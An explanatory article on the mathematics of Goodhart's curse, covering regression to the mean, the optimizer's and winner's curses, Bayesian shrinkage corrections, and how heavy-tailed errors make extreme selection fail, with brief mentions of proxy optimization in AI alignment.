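# The mathematics of Goodhart's curse

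## Why the highest-scoring option disappoints

Goodhart's curse is the tendency of a search for the highest score on an imperfect measure to pick options that the measure overrates. It can happen without bad faith or bias. Suppose a foundation has a careful assessor estimate the worth of a hundred grant proposals. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but the errors cancel on average. The foundation funds the proposal with the highest estimate. That proposal may well be good, but its estimate is probably too high, because a proposal can reach the top of the list by being overestimated as well as by being good. On average, the funded proposal is worth less than its estimate.

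Each option has a true value V, which is what the chooser wants and cannot observe. The chooser sees only a score, or proxy, U, which differs from the true value by an error X:

U = V + X

A high U can come from a high V, a high X or some of each, and the mathematics of the curse describes how much each contributes.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what happens when a powerful AI system optimizes a proxy U for human values V. The search selects for options where U is higher than V, even though nobody is looking for errors.

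*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on an earlier taxonomy of Garrabrant's and distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail. The noisy score is an example of the "regressional" kind, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. In the other three, the link between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme values, the chooser's own intervention breaks it, or another agent exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the simplest of the four and also the most fundamental, because it affects every inexact measure.

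### Regression to the mean

Take V and X to be independent and normal, each with mean zero. Write b for the share of the score's variance that comes from true value:

b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Now consider the remainder V − bU. Substituting U = V + X turns it into (1 − b)V − bX, and its covariance with U is

(1 − b)·Var(V) − b·Var(X) = 0.

The remainder and the score are jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Learning the score therefore reveals nothing about the remainder, whose mean stays at zero, so that

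E[V | U = u] = b·u = u·Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The rest of the score, (1 − b)u, is expected error. Options picked for an extreme score have, on average, a less extreme true value, an effect called regression to the mean.

If both variances are 1 in the foundation's case, b is one half. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The scores here have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages about 3.55, and the proposal that receives it has an expected true value of about 1.77. On average, half of the winning score is luck. The proportion is the same at any score, so a proposal that scored 10 would have an expected true value of 5. As the score rises, the expected shortfall and the expected true value both grow.

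### The optimizer's curse

Normal distributions make the sums easy, but the disappointment does not depend on them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their condition on the estimates is that they are *conditionally unbiased*:

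E[Uᵢ | V₁, …, Vₙ] = Vᵢ for every option i.

Each estimate equals its option's true value on average, whatever the true values are. This condition allows the errors to differ in size across options and to be correlated.

The proof has three steps and treats the true values as fixed. Let s be the option the chooser selects and t the option with the highest true value.

1. Uₛ ≥ Uₜ, because s has the highest estimate of all.
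2. Uₜ averages to Vₜ, because the estimate of t is unbiased.
3. Vₜ ≥ Vₛ, because t is truly the best.

So the average of Uₛ is at least Vₜ, which is at least the average of Vₛ. The difference between the two averages, E[Uₛ − Vₛ], is the *expected disappointment*, and it cannot be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), which gives the same argument, adds that it is zero only if the chooser is certain to pick the truly best option.

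The second step would fail for s because unbiasedness applies to an option fixed before the estimates come in, and the estimates determine s. The step works for t because t depends only on the true values.

Unbiased estimates can still be too high on average for the options that score highest. Conditional unbiasedness means that options with a given true value have an average score equal to that value. The chooser instead needs the average true value of options with a given score u, which in the normal model is b·u. The assessor's scores are therefore right on average when options are grouped by true value, but when they are grouped by score, the high scores are too high and the low scores are too low.

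Smith and Winkler named the effect, but others had come close before them. They took the idea of "postdecision surprise", the realized value minus the estimate, from work by Harrison and March in 1984. Their paper, *The Optimizer’s Curse*, also cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital investment projects. Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that Rogard, Lu and Gelman independently found the same bias in a 2007 paper on decision trees. An analyst who takes the better-looking branch at each decision, and then averages the estimates of those branches, overestimates the value of the whole tree.

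### The winner's curse in auctions

An older, related effect occurs in auctions. Thaler (1988) credits it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Suppose several oil companies want the drilling rights to the same piece of land. The rights are worth the same amount to all of them, and each company's experts produce an unbiased estimate of that amount. The company with the most optimistic experts tends to win by bidding the most, and it probably overpays.

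The winner's curse in auctions involves the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse, since both come from taking the highest of several noisy estimates at face value. But in an auction many people each estimate one object, while under the optimizer's curse one chooser estimates many. Bidders can also reason about their rivals. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (2020) explains that Robert Wilson showed why rational bidders tend to bid below their own best estimate of a common value, which is that they fear the winner's curse. The winner's curse requires a common value. The Academy contrasts this with a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where the dinner's worth to one bidder has nothing to do with its worth to another.

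Yudkowsky adds on Arbital that the optimizer's curse, unlike the winner's curse, also applies to searches that never list their options. Gradient ascent, for example, changes a candidate in small steps, each in a direction that raises the score. If the score contains errors, the steps also follow the errors that raise it. The distinction between the two terms has since blurred, and recent statistical papers such as *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, use "winner's curse" for the case with one chooser and many options.

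### How large the disappointment is

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's first example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero. Their estimated values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who chooses that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment scales with the noise, so with three equally good options it averages 85% of the estimates' standard deviation.

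The disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a falling rate. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* gives the expected distance between the largest and smallest draws as 5.02 for 100 draws and 6.48 for 1,000. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the largest draw accounts for half of that distance, so the disappointment is 2.51 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts it at about 6.45 for ten billion options, roughly four times the figure for ten. These figures assume normal errors, and the disappointment can grow faster when errors have heavier tails.

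The average disappointment also depends on how the errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser picks an option with a high estimate, so the disappointment averages half the fixed amount. If the errors are always in the same direction, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the disappointment averages zero. If they are always in opposite directions, one estimate is always too high, and the disappointment is the full amount. In practice, the errors are probably positively correlated in most cases. For example, rival plans for developing one oil field share an estimate of how much oil is there, and a mistake in it shifts the estimated values of all the plans in the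 same direction.

Equal true values are, in a sense, the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. When the options differ, the best one wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a noise of 1. The disappointment figures they published in 2006 were wrong, because of an error in their simulation model that Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants drew to their attention, and Smith and Winkler's correction of February 2007 replaced them. A selection of the rows:

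| Spacing Δ | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The effect is in the direction the original paper described, but it is considerably larger and fades more slowly. At a spacing of 1.0, where neighbouring options differ by as much as the typical error, the chooser picks the best option nearly three times in four and still overestimates the value of the pick by 0.54. Older lecture notes may give the 2006 figures, which the corrected ones replace.

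### An inflated estimate, a wrong choice, and harm

An estimate can be too high even when the chosen option is the best one. Choosing the wrong option can also leave the chooser no worse off than making no selection. The hundred proposals show the difference between overestimating an option and choosing the wrong one. On average, the best proposal is worth 2.51, while the one the foundation picks scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77. The disappointment is the 1.77 by which the estimate exceeds the pick's true value, but the foundation loses only 0.73 by not finding the best proposal. The remaining 1.04 is the gap between the winning estimate and the best proposal's value.

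*Valuing Winners* keeps these quantities separate because researchers have used more than one of them as the size of the "winner's curse". They are easy to mix up, and the faulty simulation in Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper seems to have subtracted the best option's value instead of the chosen option's. A direct calculation for their three spaced options puts the gap between the winning estimate and the best option's value at about 0.23 for a spacing of 1.0 and 0.05 for a spacing of 2.0, almost exactly the figures in the paper.

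With equal normal noise, the top score is still the best pick. The expected true value b·u rises with u, and every option has the same b, so no other rule based on the scores does better. A proposal drawn at random would be worth zero on average, and the foundation gets 1.77. The loss of 0.73 comes from imperfect information and would remain under any way of using the same scores. Gelman makes the same point about decision trees: the optimizer overestimates the value of its decisions, but the decisions themselves are not bad. Yudkowsky reports on Arbital Garrabrant's observation that, in a positively correlated normal distribution, choosing the highest proxy is the best way to get a high true value and will probably produce one. This limits the curse, and Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

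If only the estimate is wrong, the chooser can correct it and keep the same choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* supposes two unbiased estimates of each option, with independent errors. The chooser uses the first to select an option and the second to estimate its value. Because the second set of errors did not affect the selection, the disappointment averages zero. A fresh assessment of the foundation's chosen proposal would average 1.77, not 3.55. However, selecting on only part of the evidence makes the choice somewhat worse.

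The second estimate must also be unbiased, which is a stronger requirement than it sounds. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which analysts fit a simple regression model to data from randomly assigned treatments, split their sample properly, and choose the treatment with the best predicted outcome. The realized outcome is zero, so the prediction was entirely illusory. The model has the wrong form, and its predictions are much worse around the optimized treatment than across the historical data. Splitting the sample does not remove this error because both halves share it.

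When some estimates are noisier than others, the highest-scoring option can be a bad one. In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, five options are each worth 10, and another five are each worth −20. All ten estimates are unbiased, but their standard deviation is 2 for the good options and 100 for the bad ones. The highest estimate among the good options averages 12.33. A bad option's estimate stays below that if its error is less than 32.33, or about 0.32 standard deviations, which happens 63% of the time. All five bad options stay below it only about 10% of the time, so a bad option has the highest estimate about 90% of the time.

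The winning estimate averages about 99, but the option it belongs to is worth about −17. Picking one of the ten at random would be worth −5, so the chooser would have done better to ignore the scores. If the five bad options had a noise of 2 like the others, they would almost never win. They win only because their errors are more spread out. A chooser who knows that spread can discount their estimates before comparing them, which is the idea behind Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction.

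## Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence about an option's value and weigh it against what the chooser believed beforehand. In the abstract of *The optimizer’s curse* they describe this as "disciplined skepticism". The procedure, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes in full, has four steps:

1. Choose a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true values V₁, …, Vₙ before any scores come in.
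2. Describe the accuracy of the scores, as a distribution of U₁, …, Uₙ given the true values.
3. When the scores arrive, use Bayes' rule to find the posterior, which is the distribution of the true values given all the scores.
4. Rank the options by posterior mean and choose the highest.

Write V̂ᵢ for the posterior mean E[Vᵢ | U₁, …, Uₙ]. If the true values are independent draws from a normal prior with mean m and variance τ², and the errors are independent and normal with variances σᵢ², then

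V̂ᵢ = αᵢ·Uᵢ + (1 − αᵢ)·m, where αᵢ = τ² / (τ² + σᵢ²).

This correction, called shrinkage, moves each score towards the prior mean, and moves noisier scores further. The weight αᵢ is the same ratio as b in the normal model, except that it can now differ between options. For a given option, the weight is the same at every score, which is a special property of normal distributions. Shrinkage turns the foundation's average winning score of 3.55 into an accurate forecast of 1.77.

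### Why the disappointment disappears

Let s be the option that the chooser picks, by any rule that uses only the scores. Once the scores are known, s is fixed, and its average true value is its posterior mean by definition:

E[Vₛ | U₁, …, Uₙ] = V̂ₛ.

Averaging both sides over all possible scores gives

E[V̂ₛ − Vₛ] = 0.

The expected disappointment is zero. The argument does not depend on s having the highest score, so it also applies to a chooser who takes the second-best option or every option above a threshold.

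The argument requires the analyst to condition on all the scores that influenced the selection. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with product experiments. A company that tests many different changes and launches the promising ones needs no further adjustment for selection. But it does need one if it tests a single change repeatedly and analyses only the successful tests, because the failed tests are also evidence about that change.

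A similar argument shows that the correction also improves the choice, or at least does not harm it. Let k be the option with the highest posterior mean, and j the option that some other rule picks from the same scores. Then

E[Vₖ] − E[Vⱼ] = E[V̂ₖ − V̂ⱼ] ≥ 0,

because V̂ₖ is at least as large as V̂ⱼ whatever the scores are. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives this proof and remarks that Smith and Winkler did not explicitly address the question.

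Posterior means are still biased in one sense. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, compare the two kinds of estimate for a normal prior with mean zero:

| Estimate | Average error given the true value | Average error given the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score U | 0 | (1 − α)·U |
| Posterior mean V̂ | −(1 − α)·V | 0 |

An option that is truly excellent will, on average, get a posterior mean that is too low. But the chooser knows only the score, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. Van Zwet and Cator mainly argue that people who look only at striking results need shrinkage to reduce bias, although statisticians often present it as a way to accept some bias in return for less variance.

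### When the correction changes the choice

Shrinkage corrects the forecast without changing the order of the options if they all have the same prior and the same noise. If the noise is unequal, shrinkage can also change the order.

Yudkowsky's ten-option example has five precise options (worth 10, noise 2) and five noisy ones (worth −20, noise 100). Suppose the chooser knows the noise levels but not the true values, and gives all ten options a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 20. The weight on the score is then 400/404, or 0.99, for the precise options and 400/10,400, or 0.04, for the noisy ones. The correction shrinks the top noisy score from typically about 96 to 3.7, and the top precise score from typically about 12.3 to about 12.2.

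To beat 12.2 after shrinkage, a noisy option needs a score of about 317, which requires an error of more than three standard deviations. The chance that one of the five scores that high is about 0.2%, or 0.3% if the calculation also allows for variation in the precise options' scores. Without the correction, a bad option won about 90% of the time.

### Estimating the prior from the options

The chooser may not have a prior ready. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label is exact and reads 50. The other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Should the chooser take the box marked 60?

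The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. The dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves only about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The weight is therefore 5/71.5, or 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to about 49.4, so the exact box is the better choice. All nine of the other boxes actually held 45 coins.

Estimating the prior from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes. *Valuing Winners* uses a version of it, but points out that the estimated variance is unreliable when there are few options. It also points out that shrinkage towards the common average can underrate an option that really is far better than the rest.

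In their hierarchical version, Smith and Winkler treat the prior mean as uncertain and give it its own prior. The options' scores then show whether the whole group is good or bad, and each estimate shrinks towards a weighted average of the original prior mean and the average score. Rogard, Lu and Gelman also used a hierarchical analysis, along with a simulation-based correction, in their 2007 paper on decision trees. Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* that Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, while the 2007 paper studied many choices between two options.

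With a fixed prior, the posterior mean of the winner depends only on its own score, and not on how many options it beat. This seems odd, since the curse gets worse with more options. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, explains that a fixed prior already describes the whole population of options, so the other scores add no information about it. (The correction still tends to grow with the number of options, because the winning score is higher.)

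Under a hierarchical prior, the estimate for the winner depends on the other options' scores. In Senn's example, the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance ½, the winner scores 3 and the other options average 1. A fixed prior gives the winner a posterior mean of 2, however many other options there are. If the prior variance is entirely uncertainty about the group, so that all the options are equally good, Senn's formula gives 1.6 for two options, 1.27 for five and 1.01 for a hundred. If a quarter of the variance is uncertainty about the group and the rest is differences between options, it gives 2.19 for a hundred options. Senn calls this dependence on the prior "disturbing".

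### When the prior or the noise estimate is wrong

Both proofs average over the chooser's own prior and noise model, so they guarantee nothing if those are wrong. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises the puzzle of how the correction can remove disappointment when a very wide prior leaves the scores almost unchanged. If true values were as spread out as that prior assumes, noise would rarely affect the choice, but if they are less spread out, some disappointment remains. For example, if the foundation's assessor uses a prior whose standard deviation is three times too large, the weight becomes 0.9, and the forecast for the winning proposal is 3.19 when the proposal is worth 1.77.

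Even with the correct noise levels, some disappointment remains in the ten-option example. The forecast averages about 12.2, while the chosen option is worth about 9.9 on average. Disappointment averages zero over many problems whose true values are drawn from the prior, but the ten values here were fixed at 10 and −20.

Mistakes about the noise can do more damage. In the table, the prior stays the same and only the noise that the chooser assumes for the five bad options changes. Their real noise is always 100.

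| Assumed noise of the bad options | A score of 96 shrinks to | Chance of choosing a bad option | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 96 | 90% | −17 |
| 20 | 48 | 86% | −16 |
| 50 | 13.2 | 53% | −6 |
| 80 | 5.6 | 6% | 8 |
| 100 (correct) | 3.7 | 0.3% | 10 |

A chooser who thinks the noise is 20 picks a bad option almost as often as one who makes no correction. Overestimating the noise would be harmless here, but only because the noisy options happen to be the bad ones.

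Yudkowsky objects on Arbital that the Bayesian remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect estimates of variance. If either contains a large flaw, a search over a very wide space of possibilities will tend to find it. The corrected value V̂ is then another proxy, and the search selects for options where V̂ is too high.

The ten-option example supports this objection even when the chooser models the noise correctly. The prior gives the noisy options a mean value of 0, but they are all worth −20. This hardly matters with five noisy options, but the same mistake matters more as their number grows. With 500 noisy options and the same five precise ones, the chooser picks a bad option about 24% of the time, and with 5,000, about 75% of the time.

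The usual reply is that an imperfect correction can still reduce the error. In the table, a chooser who assumes a noise of 80 does nearly as well as one who knows the true figure. Even an assumed noise of 20 cuts the average disappointment from about 116 to about 66, although it barely improves the choice. The reply is convincing for a short list of options with roughly known noise, but much weaker for a very wide search, where a small flaw may decide the winner.

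### Correcting the estimate without a prior

In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) avoid using a prior. If the errors are normal and independent, the winner's score, given that it won, follows a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's score. Their estimate is the true value that would make the observed score the median of this distribution. Whatever the true values are, the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

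The correction shrinks as the winner's margin over the runner-up grows. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the runner-up scores 0. The corrected estimate is about 0.69 for a winning score of 1 and almost exactly 3 for a winning score of 3. When the margin is small, the confidence intervals can become extremely wide, so Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid method that limits their width.

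They applied their methods to an experiment on matching donations to charity, and the corrected estimates of the best treatment's effect fell below the entire conventional confidence interval. In simulations based on economic mobility data from American neighbourhoods, they found that the usual empirical Bayes corrections reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Those corrections assume a normal prior, and in general they remove the curse only if the true effects follow that prior.

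Andrews and colleagues' method takes the selection rule as given and estimates the value of whatever the rule picks. It does not improve the choice, so in the ten-option example the chooser would still pick a bad option 90% of the time.

### Shrinkage in A/B tests

Technology companies run thousands of A/B tests, which are randomized experiments that compare versions of a product, so they have plenty of data for estimating a prior. Mudd and colleagues at Meta studied 167 experiments that the company had repeated with the same treatment on a new sample. They compared three estimates from each original experiment with the result of its repeat. The average absolute error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage with one prior variance for all experiments, and 1.012 for their own method, hybrid shrinkage. Hybrid shrinkage thus reduced the error of the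 raw estimates by 21%.

Hybrid shrinkage adjusts the prior variance τ² to each experiment's score U. With a prior mean of zero, it replaces τ² with (U² + τ²)/4, so a very high score gets a wide prior and hardly shrinks. Mudd and colleagues chose this design because ordinary shrinkage shrank the estimates of real successes too much. In their simulations, ordinary shrinkage was best when its prior was correct, but it could do worse than the raw estimates when a few true effects were very large.

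*Valuing Winners* compared shrinkage with several other corrections and found that none was best for every purpose. In simulations based on data from the A/B testing platform Optimizely, shrinkage gave the lowest mean squared error. Cross-fitting, which swaps the roles of two halves of the data and averages the results, was better at removing bias in the estimate of the chosen treatment. The paper recommends using the uncorrected averages from the full sample to pick the best treatment.

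Hybrid shrinkage would do badly in the ten-option example. With the same prior and the correct noise of 100, it shrinks a bad option's score of 96 to about 18.6 and a good option's score of 12.3 to about 12, so the bad option still ranks higher. The method works when extreme scores mostly come from extreme true values, but in this example they come from large errors.

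## Light and heavy tails when the error is independent

Whether a very high score is mostly true value or mostly error depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The tail of the error is the probability that it exceeds a given size:

S(x) = P(X > x).

Assume for now that X is independent of V, so that an option's true value reveals nothing about its error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if e^(cx)·S(x) → ∞ as x → ∞ for every c > 0, where S(x) is the probability of a value above x. This means the tail falls more slowly than every exponential. All other distributions are light-tailed, including the normal and the exponential. Power laws such as S(x) = x⁻³ are heavy-tailed, and so is the log-normal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed.

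Most heavy-tailed distributions in common use are also *subexponential*, which is a slightly stronger property. It means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / S(x) → 2.

When x is large, the chance that at least one of the two errors exceeds x by itself is also about 2·S(x). A large sum is therefore almost always due to one large error. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2024) illustrates the difference with groups of people. If a random group has a high average number of Twitter followers, it probably contains one person with a huge following. If it has a high average height, most of its members are probably tall.

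### A good-or-bad example

Suppose that each option is either good (V = 1) or bad (V = 0), with equal chance, and that the chooser keeps every option with U ≥ t. A good option passes if its error is at least t − 1, and a bad one if its error is at least t. The odds that an option that passes is good are therefore

S(t − 1) / S(t).

The table gives, for three kinds of error, the share of passing options that are good. The errors have different averages, so the useful comparison is down each column.

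| Threshold t | Normal, standard deviation 1 | Exponential, rate 1 | Power law, S(x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

A bad option needs one more unit of error than a good one to pass the threshold. With normal error, that extra unit becomes very unlikely as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold keeps improving the selection. With exponential error, the extra unit always divides the probability by e, so raising the threshold above 1 makes no difference. With power-law error, the extra unit hardly matters once the threshold is high, because an error above 100 is almost as likely as an error above 99. The best threshold in this case is 2, which 56% of all options pass. Only about one option in a million passes a threshold of 100, and those options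 are barely better than a random draw.

The power-law error gives the worst results at high thresholds, even though it has the smallest standard deviation (0.87, against 1 for the other two). A chooser who knows only the typical size of the errors cannot tell which column applies.

Whether strong evidence can overcome a poor prior depends on the tail of the error. If only one option in a hundred were good, the share of good options under normal error would reach 53% at t = 5 and 99% at t = 10. Under exponential error it would stay at 2.7%, and under power-law error it would peak at 7.5% and then fall back towards 1%. John D. Cook's *Attribution based on tail probabilities* (2018) finds the same three patterns in a nearly identical problem, with the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution in place of the power law.

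### Why a very high score can be bad news

The effect is clearer with exact scores, which Smith and Winkler's correction uses. Under the power-law error, the odds that an option with a score of u is good are (u/(u − 1))⁴, for u of 2 or more. The chance that an option is good is therefore 94% for a score of 2, 71% for a score of 5 and 51% for a score of 100, so a chooser with these three options should take the one that scored 2.

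The correct posterior means reverse the ranking here, whereas shrinkage left it unchanged when the errors were normal and of equal size. The four-step procedure still works if the chooser describes the error correctly in the second step, but the normal formula does not. For the score of 100, the formula would give an estimated true value of 25, even though that option cannot be worth more than 1.

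Cunningham uses Tweedie's formula, a standard result about normal variables, to find where higher scores become bad news. If V is normal with mean zero and variance σ², and f is the density of the scores, the formula implies that

E[V | U = u] = −σ² · (d/du) ln f(u).

The expected true value therefore falls wherever ln f bends upwards. In principle, a chooser with enough scores can detect this without observing any true values, but scores are scarcest in the tail, where the shape of ln f matters most.

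Cunningham also gives an example from A/B testing, where a measured improvement of 2% with a margin of error of 1% is persuasive, but an improvement of 50% with the same margin probably means that someone set up the experiment wrongly. Sampling noise is close to normal, but mistakes in running an experiment have heavier tails than real effects do. Such mistakes are a risk for Mudd and colleagues' hybrid shrinkage, which barely adjusts the most extreme results.

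Heavy tails can also arise because the chooser does not know how noisy a score is. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagines a large set of medical trials in which the treatments' true quality is standard normal. Each trial's noise is also normal, with a standard deviation equally likely to be 1 or 3. By Neyman's formula, expected quality rises to about 0.64 at a score of 2.6, falls to 0.52 at 4.5, and climbs to 1.0 at 10. The dip occurs because a score of 4.5 is strong evidence that the trial's noise had a standard deviation of 3.

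Neyman then lets the standard deviation follow a log-normal distribution, which has no upper limit. Expected quality now peaks at 0.57, at a score of about 2.8, and does not recover at higher scores. The chooser would therefore never estimate that a treatment is in the top quarter, however high its score.

Some statisticians deliberately use heavy tails so that a model will discount outliers. Cunningham traces the idea to a 1961 paper by Bruno de Finetti. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi review proofs that such models eventually reject a conflicting source of information altogether. They warn that the proofs do not yet cover models as complex as those in routine use. Andrade and Omey (2012) use subexponential distributions for the same purpose in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*.

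### Two theorems about selection by threshold

Kwa and Thomas proved two general results about what happens to E[V | U ≥ t] as the threshold rises, which Kwa and colleagues restate in their 2024 paper. Write S_V(t) for P(V > t), the tail of the true value. The result for heavy-tailed error has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- For some p > 1, tᵖ·S_V(t)/S(t) → 0. In words, V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a linear factor.

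Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞, so very strong selection does no better on average than picking at random. Kwa and Thomas call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

The proof compares the probability that an option with true value v passes the threshold, S(t − v), with the probability for an option worth zero, S(t). For any ordinary value of v, the ratio S(t − v)/S(t) goes to 1 as t grows, because a heavy tail is almost flat far out, so ordinary true values pass in nearly their original proportions. The mean true value of the options that pass could still be higher if many of them had both a fairly large V and a fairly large X, but subexponentiality makes that combination too rare to matter. It could also be higher if V alone sometimes reached t. Each such option adds about t to the total, so their share must shrink faster than 1/t for their effect to vanish, which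 is why the theorem needs more than a linear factor. With both cases ruled out, an option that passes is most likely an ordinary one with a large error.

The result for light-tailed error has three conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- S(t + 1)/S(t) → 0.
- V has a finite mean and no upper bound.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] → ∞. The proof picks any level c and compares the options below c with those above c + 1. Among the options that pass, the ratio of the first group to the second is at most

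[S(t − c) / S(t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c) / P(V > c + 1)].

The first factor is the inverse of the odds in the good-or-bad example, shifted by c, and it goes to zero. The second factor does not change with t. Options worth less than c therefore disappear from the selection. Selection cannot make the remaining low options worse on average, so they do not keep the mean from growing. Since c can be any number, the mean grows without limit.

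The condition on S(t + 1)/S(t) is stricter than light-tailedness. Exponential error is light-tailed, but its ratio is constant, so neither theorem covers it. If V is standard normal and the error is exponential with rate 1, the mean true value levels off at 1.

When both tails are heavy and similar in weight, harder selection can keep raising the mean true value even though nearly all the top scores come from error. Suppose that S_V(x) = x^−3.5 and S(x) = x⁻³, so the error's tail is heavier by less than a linear factor. As the selection threshold t rises, the probability that a high score comes from a high true value shrinks like t^−0.5. But in those cases V is about as large as t, so the mean true value still grows roughly like t^0.5.

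If V and X have the same distribution, each makes up half the score on average, by symmetry, whether the tails are light or heavy. With normal distributions, a typical top option has roughly equal amounts of both. With heavy tails, nearly all of its score comes from one of them, which is the error half the time. If V has the heavier tail by more than a linear factor, the theorem for heavy-tailed error applies with V and X exchanged, so the average error returns to its ordinary level and the rest of the score comes from V.

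Both theorems also apply only in the limit. In Neyman's example with two noise levels, the error meets the light-tailed condition, yet expected quality falls over a range of scores before it starts to rise and keeps rising.

### Correlation among the top scorers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a different measure, the correlation ρ_α between U and V among the options whose scores are in the top fraction α. If this correlation becomes close to zero as α shrinks to zero, they call the result weak Goodhart, and if it becomes negative, strong Goodhart.

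The table lists the main cases and what happens to the mean true value in each. When both tails are power laws, the true value's tail S_V(x) falls like x⁻ᵃ and the error's tail S(x) falls like x⁻ᵇ. Both a and b are above 2, so the variances are finite.

| Error | True value | Correlation among top scorers | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Positive, falls slowly to 0 | Grows without limit |
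| Exponential | Uniform | Exactly 0 beyond some threshold | Levels off |
| Power law | Uniform | Turns negative, then approaches 0 | Rises, then returns to E[V] |
| Power law | Power law, a < b | Approaches 1 | Grows without limit |
| Power law | Power law, b < a < b + 1 | Positive, falls to 0 | Grows without limit |
| Power law | Power law, a > b + 1 | Negative, approaches 0 | Returns to E[V] |

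When both distributions are power laws, the heavier tail dominates, but selection still helps if the error's tail is only slightly heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem gives a negative correlation whenever the error's tail is heavier, but their proof establishes this only for a > b + 1. For smaller differences, their own formulas give a positive correlation and a growing mean. Restricted to a > b + 1, their result agrees with Kwa and Thomas's condition that the error's tail be heavier by more than a linear factor.

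The good-or-bad example shows how the correlation can become negative. For the power law S(x) = x⁻³, errors above x average 1.5x. At a threshold of 5, a bad option needs an error above 5 to pass, so the bad options that pass have an average score of 7.5. A good option needs an error above only 4. Errors above 4 average 6, so the good options that pass have an average score of 7, lower than the bad ones. With exponential error, the average excess over the threshold is the same for every option, so the correlation is exactly zero.

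Under exponential error, the mean true value levels off at a height that depends on the size of the error. If true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean levels off at about 0.90 when the average error is 0.1, but at only 0.58 when the average error is 1. Selection can therefore stop helping when the mean is already close to its maximum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried log-normal error with a uniform true value. They could not solve this case exactly, but their numerical calculations showed the mean true value rising, falling and then rising again to a new high. They warn that the calculations may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, Kwa and Thomas's theorem implies that the mean must eventually return to one half, because log-normal error is subexponential and the true value is bounded.

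From these results El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule for when to stop. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value across all options, it can be counterproductive to select a fraction smaller than about

α = √(ρ⁻² − 1),

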